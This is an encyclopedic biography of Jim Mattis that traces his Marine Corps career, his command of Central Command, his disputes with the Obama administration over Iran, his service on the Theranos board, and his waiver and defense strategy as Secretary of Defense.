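# Jim Mattis: Marine general, commander of US Central Command and Secretary of Defense

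## Marine Corps service and commands, 1969 to 2010

James Mattis (born 1950) is a retired United States Marine Corps general who led troops in the Gulf War, Afghanistan and Iraq. He ran American operations in the Middle East from 2010 to 2013 and served as Secretary of Defense in 2017 and 2018. Students of command read him because he wrote down his ideas about war while still serving, and because several of his decisions are still disputed.

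### Rank, command and the nature of war

In the Marine Corps, rank broadly determines how large a unit an officer may lead. Mattis's official Department of War biography, *James N. Mattis*, describes his career from leading a rifle platoon to commanding a Marine expeditionary force and then the joint commands, where a four-star general directs forces from all the services.

| Rank | Usual command | Rough size | Mattis's command |
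|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | Platoon | 40 | Platoons in the 3rd Marine Division, 1970s |
| Captain | Company | 150 to 200 | Companies in the 1st Marine Regiment |
| Lieutenant colonel | Battalion | 1,000 | 1st Battalion, 7th Marines, 1991 |
| Colonel | Regiment | 3,000 to 6,000 | 7th Marine Regiment, 1994 to 1996 |
| Brigadier general | Brigade or task force | 4,000 or more | Task Force 58, from November 2001 |
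| Major general | Division | 20,000 | 1st Marine Division, 2002 to 2004 |
| Lieutenant general | Expeditionary force | 40,000 or more | I Marine Expeditionary Force, 2006 to 2007 |
| General | Joint or theater command | Varies | Joint Forces Command, 2007 to 2010; Central Command, 2010 to 2013 |

A general who commands a theater answers to the secretary of defense and the president, both civilians. Under the American principle of civilian control, elected and appointed officials decide whether to fight and for what purpose. Officers owe them candid advice before a decision and must then obey lawful orders, including those they argued against.

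Mattis's writing also relies on a distinction, taught in modern staff colleges, between the character of war, which changes with weapons and politics, and its nature, which stays the same. Officers draw this distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Clausewitz called war more than a chameleon because it takes a different form in every case, but he found passion, chance and political purpose in every war. Throughout his years in uniform, Mattis held that the nature of war does not change, though he publicly questioned this in 2018.

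### From enlistment to Afghanistan

Mattis enlisted in the Marine Corps Reserve in 1969, at 18, and was commissioned as a second lieutenant on January 1, 1972, after earning a history degree at Central Washington University. In the 1991 Gulf War he commanded 1st Battalion, 7th Marines, which Marine Corps Gazette's *Authentic Leadership* lists among the assault battalions of Task Force Ripper. He became known for his library, which once held more than 7,000 books, and for the reading lists he gave his Marines. His call sign, "Chaos", dates from his time as a regimental commander and stood, somewhat irreverently, for "Colonel Has Another Outstanding Solution".

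In November 2001, Mattis led Task Force 58 into southern Afghanistan, becoming the first Marine to command a naval task force in combat. It combined two Marine expeditionary units, shipborne forces of roughly 2,200 people each. One flew in from the sea to seize a desert airstrip that became Forward Operating Base Rhino, and the other took Kandahar airfield on December 14. The task force stayed about two months, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2003*. Mattis wanted to cut off Kandahar and make the Taliban feel unsafe throughout the south. He also told reporters that the Marines now owned a piece of Afghanistan, which the Pentagon scrambled to disavow, according to Christopher Cooper's *Wall Street Journal* article *How a Marine Lost His Command In Race to Baghdad* (2004).

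The lasting dispute over that campaign concerns Mattis's refusal to send helicopters immediately to wounded soldiers on the morning of December 5, 2001. An American bomber had mistakenly dropped a 2,000-pound guided bomb on a Special Forces team under Captain Jason Amerine, who was helping Hamid Karzai, the future Afghan president, raise a militia. Rhino had 14 helicopters, 45 minutes' flight away. *The Green Berets Who Saved Karzai* (Blehm, 2010) reconstructs the scene at Rhino from witnesses' accounts. Major Rob Cairnes, a Special Forces liaison officer, asked for an evacuation. Mattis asked how the men had been hurt and whether they were still under fire, but Cairnes could not tell him. Mattis refused to launch until someone could assure him that the ground was secure. He said he had nearly a thousand Marines to protect and would not risk his aircraft in daylight for an unknown number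 of casualties. About 20 minutes later, two more soldiers pressed him. He told them he would send helicopters once he had fighters overhead, or after dark, and had the two soldiers escorted out.

Air Force special operations crews, about three hours away, flew the rescue instead. Three Americans and a number of Afghans died. When President-elect Donald Trump chose Mattis to lead the Pentagon in 2016, Amerine wrote that Mattis "was indecisive and betrayed his duty to us". Task & Purpose's *Some Call This Mattis' One Mistake In Battle* included both that charge and a defense from Bing West, a Marine veteran then writing a book with Mattis. West argued that a commander must weigh the people he might save against those he might lose, and the article also cited a hasty rescue in Afghanistan in 2005 in which 16 people died. This is a fair argument for caution in general, but in this case other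 crews flew the rescue from much farther away.

Nobody tested either account under oath. NBC DFW reported that the military never formally investigated Mattis's actions, and Amerine wrote that the 5th Special Forces Group had chosen not to ask for an inquiry. The detailed record therefore comes largely from men whom Mattis turned away, and he had not commented publicly by the end of 2016. Two of the three Americans died at once, and it is unknown whether an earlier flight would have saved the third.

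### The drive to Baghdad

Mattis commanded the 1st Marine Division in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Groen (2006), in *With the 1st Marine Division in Iraq, 2003*, puts the division at about 20,000 Marines and sailors with 8,000 vehicles. Before it crossed the border, Mattis gave every member a one-page letter, reprinted in Leading Blog's *No Better Friend, No Worse Enemy* (2019). Its best-known line is "Engage your brain before you engage your weapon." Mattis promised that the division would destroy the forces that chose to fight, but wrote that it had no quarrel with the Iraqi people or with soldiers who surrendered, and asked for "chivalry and soldierly compassion" toward them. He also told Marines to expect chemical attacks and human shields and to "take it all in stride".

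Mattis's one-page letter was an example of commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and limits plain enough for a corporal out of radio contact to decide for himself. Its closing motto, "No Better Friend, No Worse Enemy", adapts a saying attributed to the Roman general Sulla. The Marine Corps later put the letter's last lines at the head of the first chapter of its leadership manual, *Leading Marines*.

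Mattis's plan depended on speed. He followed maneuver warfare, a doctrine in which small, fast forces slip through gaps and confuse an enemy instead of fighting their way forward along a front. In late March, higher headquarters halted the advance to let supplies catch up. His lead troops were close to an undefended Tigris crossing, and staying there would have revealed it to the enemy, so he had to pull back men who had just taken casualties to win the ground. "And Marines don't like doing that," he told Inside the Pentagon's *Marine General*.

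On April 4 Mattis relieved Colonel Joe Dowdy, who commanded the 6,000 Marines of the 1st Regiment. Dowdy was the only senior officer of any service to lose a command during the invasion. The Los Angeles Times' *Marine Commander Relieved of Duties* reported at the time that Dowdy's superiors thought he was too cautious, and that some enlisted Marines feared a faster pace would mean more deaths.

Cooper later interviewed Dowdy and about 20 officers and enlisted men, who gave a mixed account of his command. Dowdy's column waited outside Nasiriyah for more than 24 hours while another unit fought ahead of it, and he conceded afterward that he should have been more decisive. Exhausted, he nodded off for about five minutes in front of Brigadier General John Kelly, Mattis's assistant commander. He had also failed to order repairs to a captured runway. But his regiment succeeded in its main job, which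 was to act as a decoy near the city of Kut while the rest of the division went around. Kelly then pushed him to attack Kut. Dowdy went in and met resistance. With Kelly urging him forward on one line and division headquarters urging withdrawal on another, he chose the 170-mile bypass. His men drove it in about half the time allotted and arrived in time for the fight for Baghdad. One Marine had died under his command.

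Nobody had ordered Dowdy to go through Kut. Under the rules of maneuver warfare the decision was his, and he lost command of his regiment partly because of how he made it. King (2019), who interviewed Mattis in 2016, sees the relief as consistent with delegating the decision. In *The Firing Line*, he argues that a general who delegates has to trust his subordinates and must replace one once that trust is gone. Mattis told King that he deeply regretted relieving Dowdy but thought it essential. He had previously said less about it. Tom Ricks, in *As Kelly Eyes The Door, A Look Back At Him And Mattis*, notes that Mattis declined to discuss it even with an official Marine historian. Dowdy remembered telling Mattis in the tent, "I love my Marines, and I don't want to waste their lives." Dowdy's next evaluation faulted him for being "overly concerned about the welfare" of his men.

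### Fallujah and Mukaradeeb

The division returned in early 2004 to take over Anbar province, west of Baghdad. Mattis had arranged training in local culture and encouraged his men to grow moustaches. In a new letter, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *U.S. Marines Depart Iraq Proudly* (2010), he added "First, do no harm" to the old motto and warned that the enemy would try to make Marines hate all Iraqis.

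On March 31 insurgents in Fallujah killed four American security contractors, and a crowd hung two of the bodies from a bridge. Mattis and his superior, Lieutenant General James Conway, advised against a large assault because they thought a battle in a crowded city would turn its people against the Marines. They wanted to recover the remains, identify the killers and go after them in raids. Officials in Washington wanted a prompt and visible response, and Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the senior American commander in Iraq, passed down the order to attack. Mattis obeyed, and his battalions entered the city in the first week of April.

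The Marines had been fighting in Fallujah for only a few days when members of the Iraqi Governing Council threatened to resign over civilian deaths. Paul Bremer, the American administrator of Iraq, and General John Abizaid, then head of Central Command, stopped the assault on April 9. Mattis objected because he believed he was close to finishing. He then negotiated with insurgent leaders, and at the end of the month the Marines handed the city to a locally raised brigade that soon fell apart. In November American forces took Fallujah in a much larger battle that Mattis had helped to plan. In hindsight, his advice to use raids instead of an assault, and then to continue the assault once it had begun, looks sound, though nobody can know whether raids would have worked or what harm a few more days of fighting in April would have done.

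At 3 a.m. one night in May, Mattis alone made the decision to approve an airstrike on what his intelligence section had identified as an enemy safe house at Mukaradeeb, near the Syrian border. He said the decision took him 30 seconds. Iraqis reported that the bombs had hit a wedding party and killed 42 civilians, 14 of them children. Mattis found a wedding so far out in the desert implausible and pointed to the presence of more than two dozen men of military age. Asked about footage of a child's burial, he said he had not seen the pictures and added, "I don't have to apologize for the conduct of my men." Other American officials also disputed that there had been a wedding, but the Associated Press obtained video of the celebration, and further footage showed musical instruments and decorations in the wreckage. Given this footage, the remoteness of the site is weak evidence against a wedding.

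### Hybrid wars, counterinsurgency and Haditha

Later in 2004 Mattis took over the Marine Corps Combat Development Command in Quantico, Virginia, which writes doctrine. He first made headlines in that post in February 2005, for remarks on a panel in San Diego. Speaking of Afghan men who beat women for going unveiled, he said that it was "fun to shoot some people" and that he liked brawling. General Michael Hagee, the Corps' commandant, said that Mattis should have chosen his words more carefully and that Mattis agreed, but did not punish him.

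That November Mattis and Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine officer and analyst, published "Future Warfare: The Rise of Hybrid Wars" in the journal *Proceedings*. The Pentagon was then sorting threats into four kinds: traditional, irregular, catastrophic and disruptive. Mattis and Hoffman expected capable enemies to mix them. Because no one could match American power at sea or in the air, they argued, opponents would gather in cities and other difficult terrain, where it counted for less, and combine guerrilla methods, terrorism and advanced weapons. They advised spending money where enemies were actually fighting. They also criticized the hope that technology would let the United States dictate how wars went, because the enemy "has a vote". They believed new tools could change war's character but never its nature. Hoffman later developed the idea in a monograph, *Conflict in the 21st Century*.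 The term spread and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, was stretched to cover crime, cyberattacks, currency manipulation and propaganda.

Mattis and Army Lieutenant General David Petraeus also sponsored the counterinsurgency manual that both services issued in December 2006. The manual directed commanders to put the safety of the population ahead of the number of enemies killed, reasoning that careless force creates more insurgents and that a government people accept as legitimate finally defeats them. Mattis had already written much of this in his letters to the division.

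By then he had moved to California to lead I Marine Expeditionary Force, a post that gave him authority to decide which charges from Haditha went to trial. Marines had killed 24 Iraqi civilians in that town on November 19, 2005, after a roadside bomb killed a Marine. Prosecutors charged four enlisted men over the killings and four officers over the failure to investigate or report them. During 2007 Mattis dismissed the charges against several of the accused and sent others to court-martial, including the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Chessani. When he cleared Lance Corporal Justin Sharratt of murder, Mattis wrote that the law did not require calm reflection from men under attack.

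He was harder on senior officers and recommended letters of censure for some, including the division's commanding general. King quotes his view that when junior Marines lack proper training, "their superiors must be held to account". King also says Mattis fired Chessani, the battalion commander, but Chessani had lost that post months before Mattis arrived. A military judge threw out Chessani's case in 2008 because a lawyer who had helped to investigate Haditha had sat in on Mattis's legal meetings, which created an appearance of improper influence. No court convicted anyone of the 24 killings. Mattis kept urging restraint. After a Pentagon survey found that only 40 percent of Marines would report a comrade for abusing civilians, he told his troops in May 2007 that any show of disgust toward Iraqis was a victory for al-Qaeda.

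### Joint Forces Command and the 2008 memorandum

In November 2007 Mattis became a four-star general and took charge of two commands in Norfolk, Virginia. Joint Forces Command, which had about 2,800 military and civilian positions, trained the American services to fight together. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which he led until September 2009, was responsible for modernizing the alliance's forces and doctrine.

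On August 14, 2008, Mattis told his American staff to stop using effects-based operations, a method air power planners had developed around the time of the Gulf War. Planners using it decide how they want the enemy's behavior to change and work back to the actions that should produce that change, rather than starting with what to destroy. Joint Forces Command had added two elaborate tools, "system-of-systems analysis" and "operational net assessment", which mapped an opponent's politics, economy and armed forces as linked nodes.

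Mattis began *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* with what the method does well. A power grid or a railway is a closed system with known parts, so an engineer can work out what will fail if a bomb destroys one of them, and can check afterward. But an enemy at war has free will and adapts, and the variables around him are unlimited, so, Mattis wrote, "it is not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action". A method that promises such predictions requires more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can have. Headquarters then grow as they search for that knowledge, decisions move up the chain of command, and officers in the field wait for instructions they can barely understand.

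His main example was Israel's war against Hezbollah in 2006. Postwar studies found that Israeli officers could not understand the new vocabulary, and that believers in the method had expected precision air strikes to paralyze the enemy with little need for ground troops. He cited Kosovo and the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq as other cases where precision fires alone had not been enough. He wanted to replace the method with mission-type orders, which tell a subordinate what to achieve and why but let him decide how, and with the approach to campaign design in chapter 4 of the counterinsurgency manual. He kept some parts of the method, such as the analysis of nodes for targeting and the study of a society's history and culture, but ordered an end to the use of its terms, "effective immediately".

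Many readers cheered, and the first comments in Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations (Updated)* (2008) include more than one "Hallelujah". A master sergeant, however, doubted that effects-based operations had caused Israel's failure and blamed the country's civilian leaders. His doubt was reasonable, since Mattis himself allowed that the Israeli army had done badly for several reasons, and one war is not enough evidence to separate them.

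Defenders of the method gave two main answers. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argued that Mattis had described a corrupted version of it, since the original principles neither required perfect intelligence nor stifled initiative. Airmen went further in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*. They said the 1991 air campaign had probably saved thousands of soldiers and Marines by wrecking Iraq's forces before the ground attack. They also argued that if the planners of the 2003 invasion had started from the outcome they wanted, they would have had to think about what came after Baghdad fell.

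The second reply has merit, but it defends a principle Mattis still held, that commanders should begin with ends and fit their means to them. He denied that a staff could calculate how bombing would change minds, and neither reply shows that it can. Mattis did not persuade the Air Force. In 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO*, its forthcoming doctrine still endorsed an effects-based approach, now described as "a way of thinking about, planning, and executing operations".

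Over lunch with Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, Mattis recommended closing Joint Forces Command by writing "Disband JFCOM" on a napkin. On August 9, 2010, two days before Mattis took over Central Command, Gates announced plans to close it.

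## Central Command and the Hoover Institution, 2010 to 2016

On August 11, 2010, Mattis took over Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters in Tampa, Florida, that runs American military operations in the Middle East and parts of Central and South Asia. His region covered 20 countries, from Egypt to Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and half a billion people. U.S. Central Command's *James Mattis* puts the forces under him at more than 200,000. Most of them were fighting in Afghanistan or winding down the war in Iraq. Other generals ran those two campaigns from Kabul and Baghdad under Mattis's oversight. He also planned for possible future wars, dealt with the region's armed forces and advised the secretary of defense and the president.

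### What he told Congress

Each year the head of Central Command gives Congress a posture statement, a written account of the threats in the region and the forces he needs. In *The Posture of U.S. Central Command* (2011), Mattis called Afghanistan his main effort. More than 370,000 American, allied and Afghan troops and police were serving there, up from fewer than 270,000 a year earlier, and he described progress as "indisputable", though partly fragile and reversible. As evidence, he noted that 57 percent of the violence that winter had occurred in 12 of the country's 401 districts. That figure shows where the fighting was, not who was winning, and winter was the quiet season. Countering Iran came third in his list of nine tasks, after Afghanistan and Pakistan.

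A year later, in *The Posture of U.S. Central Command*, Mattis (2012) moved Iran to the top of his concerns, calling it the "single greatest threat" to American interests and to stability in the region. The last combat units had left Iraq, and he expected the American presence to become increasingly naval. Iran could threaten ships with mines, small boats, submarines and missiles, so he asked for more missile defense at sea, minesweeping, amphibious ships, surveillance and weapons against fast attack craft. He also reported that more than 612 Americans had been killed and 8,251 wounded under his command since August 2010.

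His last statement, *The Posture of U.S. Central Command* (2013), listed five threats from Iran: the nuclear program, forces that could close sea lanes, ballistic missiles, a network of proxies, and cyberattacks. But he thought "perhaps the greatest risk" was a belief among America's partners that the United States would not stay. He asked Congress to keep paying for the Afghan army and police through 2018. In hearings that month, according to Breaking Defense's *Mattis*, he recommended leaving 13,600 American troops in Afghanistan, continuing to talk with Iran, and staying out of Syria's civil war. He also complained that uncertainty over the Pentagon's budget unnerved allies. Automatic spending cuts had just kept the aircraft carrier *Truman* from sailing to the Gulf.

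### The dispute over Iran

Soon after picking Mattis to lead Central Command, President Barack Obama asked him for his priorities. "Number one Iran. Number two Iran. Number three Iran," Mattis answered, according to an official who was present and later spoke to The Washington Post (*As a general, Mattis urged action against Iran*, 2017). The answer unsettled civilians who wanted him to watch a wider range of dangers.

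Mattis and Obama clashed seriously in the summer of 2011. Militias armed by Iran were firing rockets at American bases in Iraq, and 15 American troops died in June, the deadliest month for them there in more than two years. Mattis proposed hitting back inside Iran, with the support of the American ambassador and the commander in Iraq. One option was a night strike on a power plant or an oil refinery. Obama thought an attack on Iranian soil would widen a conflict he had promised to end, and other officials doubted that a strike small enough to be proportionate would achieve anything. Obama allowed Mattis to go after militia leaders inside Iraq instead.

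Ten Americans died in Iraq in the last five months of the year. White House officials credited the response. Mattis's allies agreed that it had slowed the rockets, but believed Iran had learned that it could kill Americans without facing retaliation at home. The casualty figures are not enough to tell who was right, because American troops were leaving Iraq throughout those months, so the militias had fewer targets.

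In October 2011 the Justice Department announced that it had foiled an Iranian plot to kill the Saudi ambassador by bombing Cafe Milano, a restaurant in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *‘Act of war’*, which quotes at length from Mattis's 2019 memoir, *Call Sign Chaos*, reports that he learned of the plot from his duty officer after the press conference. Mattis wrote that he had seen intelligence recording Tehran's approval. He wanted Obama to make the evidence public, as Woodrow Wilson had done in 1917 with a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance, and then to retaliate with force. The administration treated the plot as a crime. Mattis also pressed for more covert operations against Iran and efforts to stop its arms shipments to Syria and Yemen.

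His naval proposals began with the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which much of the world's oil passes. Iran's likely first move in a war was to mine it. Mattis reckoned that clearing the mines could take three weeks and kill Americans, but that the boats that laid them were easy targets in port. He asked for permission to sink the boats as soon as he had solid intelligence that crews were loading mines, because he would then have only a few hours to act. The White House feared that one bad report could start a war. Early in 2012 the two sides compromised by agreeing that Obama would make the decision himself, but quickly, without the usual round of meetings.

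In January 2012, when Iranian commanders were threatening to sink American ships, Mattis asked for a third aircraft carrier group in the Gulf. The Navy had 11 carriers, and Obama wanted to shift forces toward China. Lake (2012) reported in *As Obama Preaches Patience, Mattis Prepares for War With Iran* that Mattis heard none was available. Bryan Clark, then an aide to the Navy's top admiral, recalled in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *It's Official* that Mattis's insistence on keeping even two carriers there strained the Navy's budget.

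The White House also rejected Mattis's plan to set a trap for Iranian pilots. After an Iranian fighter attacked an American drone over the Gulf, he proposed sending another drone along the same route, with F-18s waiting out of sight to shoot the Iranian aircraft down if it attacked again. Accounts of the first incident differ. According to Marine Corps Times' *In new book, Mattis takes shots at the president*, Iran shot the drone down in 2011. The Examiner's chronology puts the incident in late 2012, which fits an attack the Pentagon announced that November. Mattis later recalled, in remarks carried by Marine Corps Times, that the Iranian pilot had fired three times and missed.

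All this led Obama's advisers to think Mattis was too eager for a confrontation, and Leon Panetta, Secretary of Defense from July 2011, wrote in his memoir that they distrusted him for that reason. His manner added to their distrust. He rehearsed the Iran war plan relentlessly and joked that Iran's navy would end up at "the bottom of the ocean". Diplomats he briefed in Qatar had the impression that he was describing a third world war. According to Lake's sources, he also told his analysts to disregard the official intelligence estimate that Iran had suspended its nuclear weapons work in 2003. After secret talks with Iran began in the summer of 2012, his weekly classified letter to the secretary, which the Pentagon forwarded to the White House, became an irritant. Superiors suggested that he write about something else, but he refused to soften the letter.

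Panetta later told the Post that some of the distrust was unjustified. He blamed White House staff for "not having the maturity to look at all of the options" that a president should see. Mattis said he wanted "calculated actions" to keep Iran from dragging the United States into a war, and parts of his record support this. He proposed a direct line to the Iranian military so that neither side would misread the other, but the White House turned it down for fear of a diplomatic backlash. The Atlantic Council described him in 2012 as a prudent planner who wanted to keep any incident in the Gulf from escalating. The journalist Thomas Ricks, quoted by TheBlaze (2013), reported that Mattis had annoyed civilians by asking "And then what?" about an attack on Iran.

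Panetta's defense is convincing for the strike plans of 2011, since a president can read a proposal and reject it without harm. It is weaker for the minelaying boats, because Mattis wanted advance authority to take action that could have started a war, based on his own reading of the intelligence. Even Panetta thought it understandable that the president should "play a key role" in that decision.

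### The 2013 departure

Mattis left Central Command on March 22, 2013, about five months short of the customary three-year term, and General Lloyd Austin succeeded him. Mattis wrote in his memoir that in December 2012 he received an "unauthorized phone call" warning him that the Pentagon would announce his relief within the hour. Ricks had earlier heard that an aide passed Mattis a note during a meeting, after the announcement, and the Washington Examiner repeated this version in *Obama Fires Top General Without Even a Phone Call* (2013). In both accounts, neither the president nor the secretary of defense told him first.

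The Pentagon denied pushing him out. Its spokesman, George Little, told Fox News that commanders at this level served 2.7 years on average and Mattis would have served 2.6. By those figures his tenure was of ordinary length, but they do not explain why he learned of his replacement as he did, in the middle of a policy dispute. Fox's sources described him clashing with Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, over Iran. Mackubin Owens, a scholar and Marine veteran quoted by the Washington Examiner, also cited disagreements over Afghanistan, Pakistan and the Arab uprisings. Owens wrote that Mattis wanted to plan for what Iran was able to do, such as closing the strait, not only for what officials assumed it would do.

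White House officials did not regard the change as a firing, and Matthew Spence, who had worked with Mattis in the administration, said that he "was not a runaway general". Mattis believed that Obama had dismissed him for his advice. He cited his arguments in 2010 against withdrawing all troops from Iraq, in 2011 for retaliating over the Washington plot, and in 2012 for keeping a small force in Afghanistan. *Firing a General For the Sake of a Feasible Strategy*, an article in Georgetown's journal of international affairs, defended the removal as a sign that the administration was holding to a pragmatic strategy. Under civilian control of the military, Obama could replace Mattis even if he had done nothing wrong. A president about to negotiate with Iran could reasonably want a commander whose views were closer to his own, and Mattis made much the same argument about himself when he resigned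 in 2018.

### The Hoover Institution

In August 2013 Mattis became a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford University. He told the institution that he began his memoir with Bing West that September. Federal ethics rules kept him from publishing it once he was under consideration for office. He also discussed the nature of war, a theme of his writing as a Marine, in an interview for the institution's *Uncommon Knowledge* series.

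His fullest statement on strategy from these years was his testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on January 27, 2015. The American Security Project's *Global Challenges and U.S. National Security Strategy* lists him alongside Admiral William Fallon, another former head of Central Command. Mattis argued that the United States had been reacting to one crisis after another without a coherent strategy. He told the senators that the international order the country had built after 1945 would not sustain itself, and that they should repeal the automatic budget cuts, which in his view were doing more harm than any enemy in the field. He also warned against telling enemies in advance when American troops would leave or which forces the president had ruled out, a criticism of Obama's practice in Afghanistan and against the Islamic State (ISIS). The criticism has some force, but Mattis gave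 little weight to the fact that an announced date can also push an ally to prepare and reassure voters at home.

In August 2016 Mattis published *Warriors and Citizens*, which he edited with Kori Schake, a Hoover scholar and former official in the George W. Bush administration. The book examines whether a public with few personal ties to its all-volunteer forces still understands them. Its contributors used national surveys that the polling firm YouGov conducted in 2013 and 2014, which repeated many questions from a study of the late 1990s to track changes. They found that the public greatly respected the military but knew little about it. Schake and Mattis did not think this gap threatened civilian control, but they worried that an uninformed public was letting politicians impose social changes that reduced the forces' fighting power. That claim goes well beyond the surveys, since polls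 can measure what people know about the military but not how a personnel policy affects a unit in combat.

Iran remained his main concern. In a Washington speech in April 2016, quoted by Fortune (2016), he called its government "the single most enduring threat to stability and peace in the Middle East". He also hinted at some understanding between Iran and ISIS, saying it was "more than happenstance" that ISIS had not attacked the country. The Intercept (2017) criticized him for the remark. It was a poor inference, because Iran was then backing the militias fighting ISIS in Iraq, and ISIS gunmen attacked Tehran in June 2017.

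### Company boards and the Emirates

The Los Angeles Times' *Trump picks retired Marine Gen. James Mattis as Defense secretary* (2016) noted that Mattis had served on the boards of General Dynamics and Theranos. General Dynamics, which builds tanks and submarines for the American military, paid him more than $900,000, including stock, between 2013 and 2017.

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, claimed that it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Mattis met its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, while he led Central Command, and wanted to try the device in combat areas. In mid-2012 a Defense Department official evaluating the device, whose job included raising safety questions, asked the Food and Drug Administration about the company's plan to distribute its tests without the agency's clearance. Holmes appealed to Mattis about the inquiry in August, and within hours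 he forwarded their exchange to military officials, asking "how do we overcome this new obstacle".

Less than a year later he asked to join the company's board. The Pentagon agreed in July 2013, on condition that he not represent Theranos in any dealings over the device or its purchase by the Defense Department or the Navy. He stayed until January 2017, more than a year after press investigations cast doubt on the technology. The Securities and Exchange Commission later accused the company of fraud.

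In September 2021 Mattis testified for the prosecution at Holmes's trial. He told the jury that he had invested about $85,000 of his own money and that the board seat paid $150,000 a year. He said he had not known that Theranos ran many of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, and that he knew of no case in which the military had used its device in the field, although Holmes had told investors otherwise. He also said that after the press reports of 2015 he no longer knew what to believe about the company. The jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of defrauding investors. By his account, Mattis was one of the people she misled, but that does not excuse the 2012 email, which he sent as a serving commander before he had any field test results.

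His work for the United Arab Emirates stayed out of public view for longer. As commander he had called the country one of America's strongest friends in the region. In June 2015, three months after the Emirates joined a Saudi-led war against the Houthi rebels in Yemen, he applied to the Marine Corps and the State Department for permission to advise its de facto ruler, Mohamed bin Zayed. According to NoonPost, the advice was to cover operational, tactical, informational and ethical aspects of the war. Forever Wars' *So How Much of The Yemen War Is Jim Mattis’ Fault?* describes the military's approval as routine. A Washington Post investigation, carried by Stars and Stripes (2022), counted 280 military retirees, including Mattis, who had sought to work for the Emirates in seven years.

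A second Post investigation, which Common Dreams summarized in February 2024, revealed that Mattis had advised on Yemen. He had left the role out of his public work history and his financial disclosure when he became secretary. The records also mentioned a speech in Abu Dhabi with a planned fee of $100,000, though a later clarification described the speech as unpaid. The 2015 approvals show that he had sought permission for the work, but they do not explain why he omitted it from the public record in 2017, when he was about to oversee American support for the same war and would ask Trump to lift restrictions on that support.

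## Secretary of Defense, 2017 to 2018

On December 1, 2016, President-elect Donald Trump announced that he would nominate Mattis as secretary of defense. Mattis had left the Marine Corps less than four years earlier. Federal law barred regular officers from the post for seven years after they left active duty, so Congress had to waive the rule before he could serve.

### The seven-year rule and the waiver

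Congress created the rule in the National Security Act of 1947, when generals of the Second World War were national heroes and the country was building a large permanent military. The waiting period was originally ten years. Congress had waived it only once, in 1950, for General George Marshall, and had stated then that it should approve no more military men after him.

The Senate passed the Mattis waiver on January 12, 2017, by 81 votes to 17. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, opposed it on principle. In her speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing for an Exception to a Limitation Against Appointment of Persons* (2017), she repeated four reasons for the rule, which two expert witnesses had given senators that week: a civilian brings a wider range of experience, generals who hope for the job may start to act like politicians, a former officer may favor his own service,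 and the United States wants to show other countries that civilians can control an army. Both witnesses had still supported an exception, one because of Mattis's qualities and the other because of the incoming administration's. If either reason was enough, Gillibrand argued, "this exception now can swallow the whole rule". Jeff Merkley of Oregon added that, in a complex world, senators could cite an emergency to justify an exception at almost any time.

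Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, compared the dangers of 2017 with those of 1950 and noted that three former secretaries with mainly civilian careers supported Mattis. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the reason he heard most often was that Mattis would make up for Trump's inexperience in defense and foreign policy. Eliot Cohen, one of the two witnesses, had testified that he would have opposed the waiver if the new administration had not worried him so much. He expected Mattis to be "a stabilizing and moderating force". Reed voted yes but promised to oppose any future waiver.

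The House agreed the next day by 268 to 151, with 36 Democrats in favor (Bertuca, 2017, *House passes Mattis waiver*). Many of the Democrats who voted no were protesting against Trump's transition team, which had stopped Mattis from testifying to the House Armed Services Committee after he had agreed to appear. Mac Thornberry, the committee's Republican chairman, also thought this was a mistake, but he wanted a secretary in place on the first day (Congressional Record, 2017, *Providing for Exception to Limitation Against Appointment of Persons*). The Senate confirmed Mattis on January 20 by 98 to 1, with only Gillibrand voting against him.

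Her warning about precedent proved right in January 2021, when Congress passed another waiver for Lloyd Austin, who had followed Mattis at Central Command. Cohen's argument was an odd reason to waive a rule about civilian control, because he hoped a retired general would restrain an elected leader.

The balance between civilians and officers came up again in November 2018, when the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress had set up to review Mattis's defense strategy, published *Providing for the Common Defense*. The report found that civilian voices in the Pentagon were "relatively muted" on central questions of policy. The commission was most concerned about decisions on which forces to send to which region. It thought these decisions, which are political as well as military, were drifting toward the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top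 officer. It did not ask for new laws, because it believed the secretary and his civilian staff already had the necessary powers and were not using them effectively. Kathleen Hicks, the other witness who had supported the waiver, was one of the commissioners.

O'Hanlon (2018), in *Is civilian control of the military eroding?*, called the finding seriously overstated. He conceded that Mattis had taken too long to assemble a civilian team and blamed the delay on the administration's internal politics. But he saw civilians and officers agreeing on Russia, China, Afghanistan and Syria. These examples do not fully answer the complaint, because two groups can agree on a policy even if one of them made most of the decisions.

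### The 2018 National Defense Strategy

On January 19, 2018, Mattis released the unclassified summary of his National Defense Strategy, which ranks threats and sets priorities for forces and spending. The Pentagon had concentrated on terrorists and insurgents since 2001. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) replaced terrorism with competition between states as the main concern and made China and Russia the principal priorities. It accused China of intimidating its neighbors and militarizing the South China Sea, and Russia of violating borders and trying to break up NATO. North Korea and Iran, which it called "rogue regimes", came second, although Mattis had once told Obama that Iran was his first, second and third priority.

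A month later, on a flight home from Europe, a reporter asked him why he had made the competition so explicit. He pointed to China's island outposts, Russia's seizure of Crimea and its interference in elections. "All we did was account for it in writing," he said, according to the Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C*.

The strategy's three lines of effort were to build a more lethal force, to strengthen alliances and attract new partners, and to reform the Pentagon's business practices so that it got more for its money. Mattis also wanted allies and rivals to know what the United States would defend, without rivals being able to predict where its forces would deploy next.

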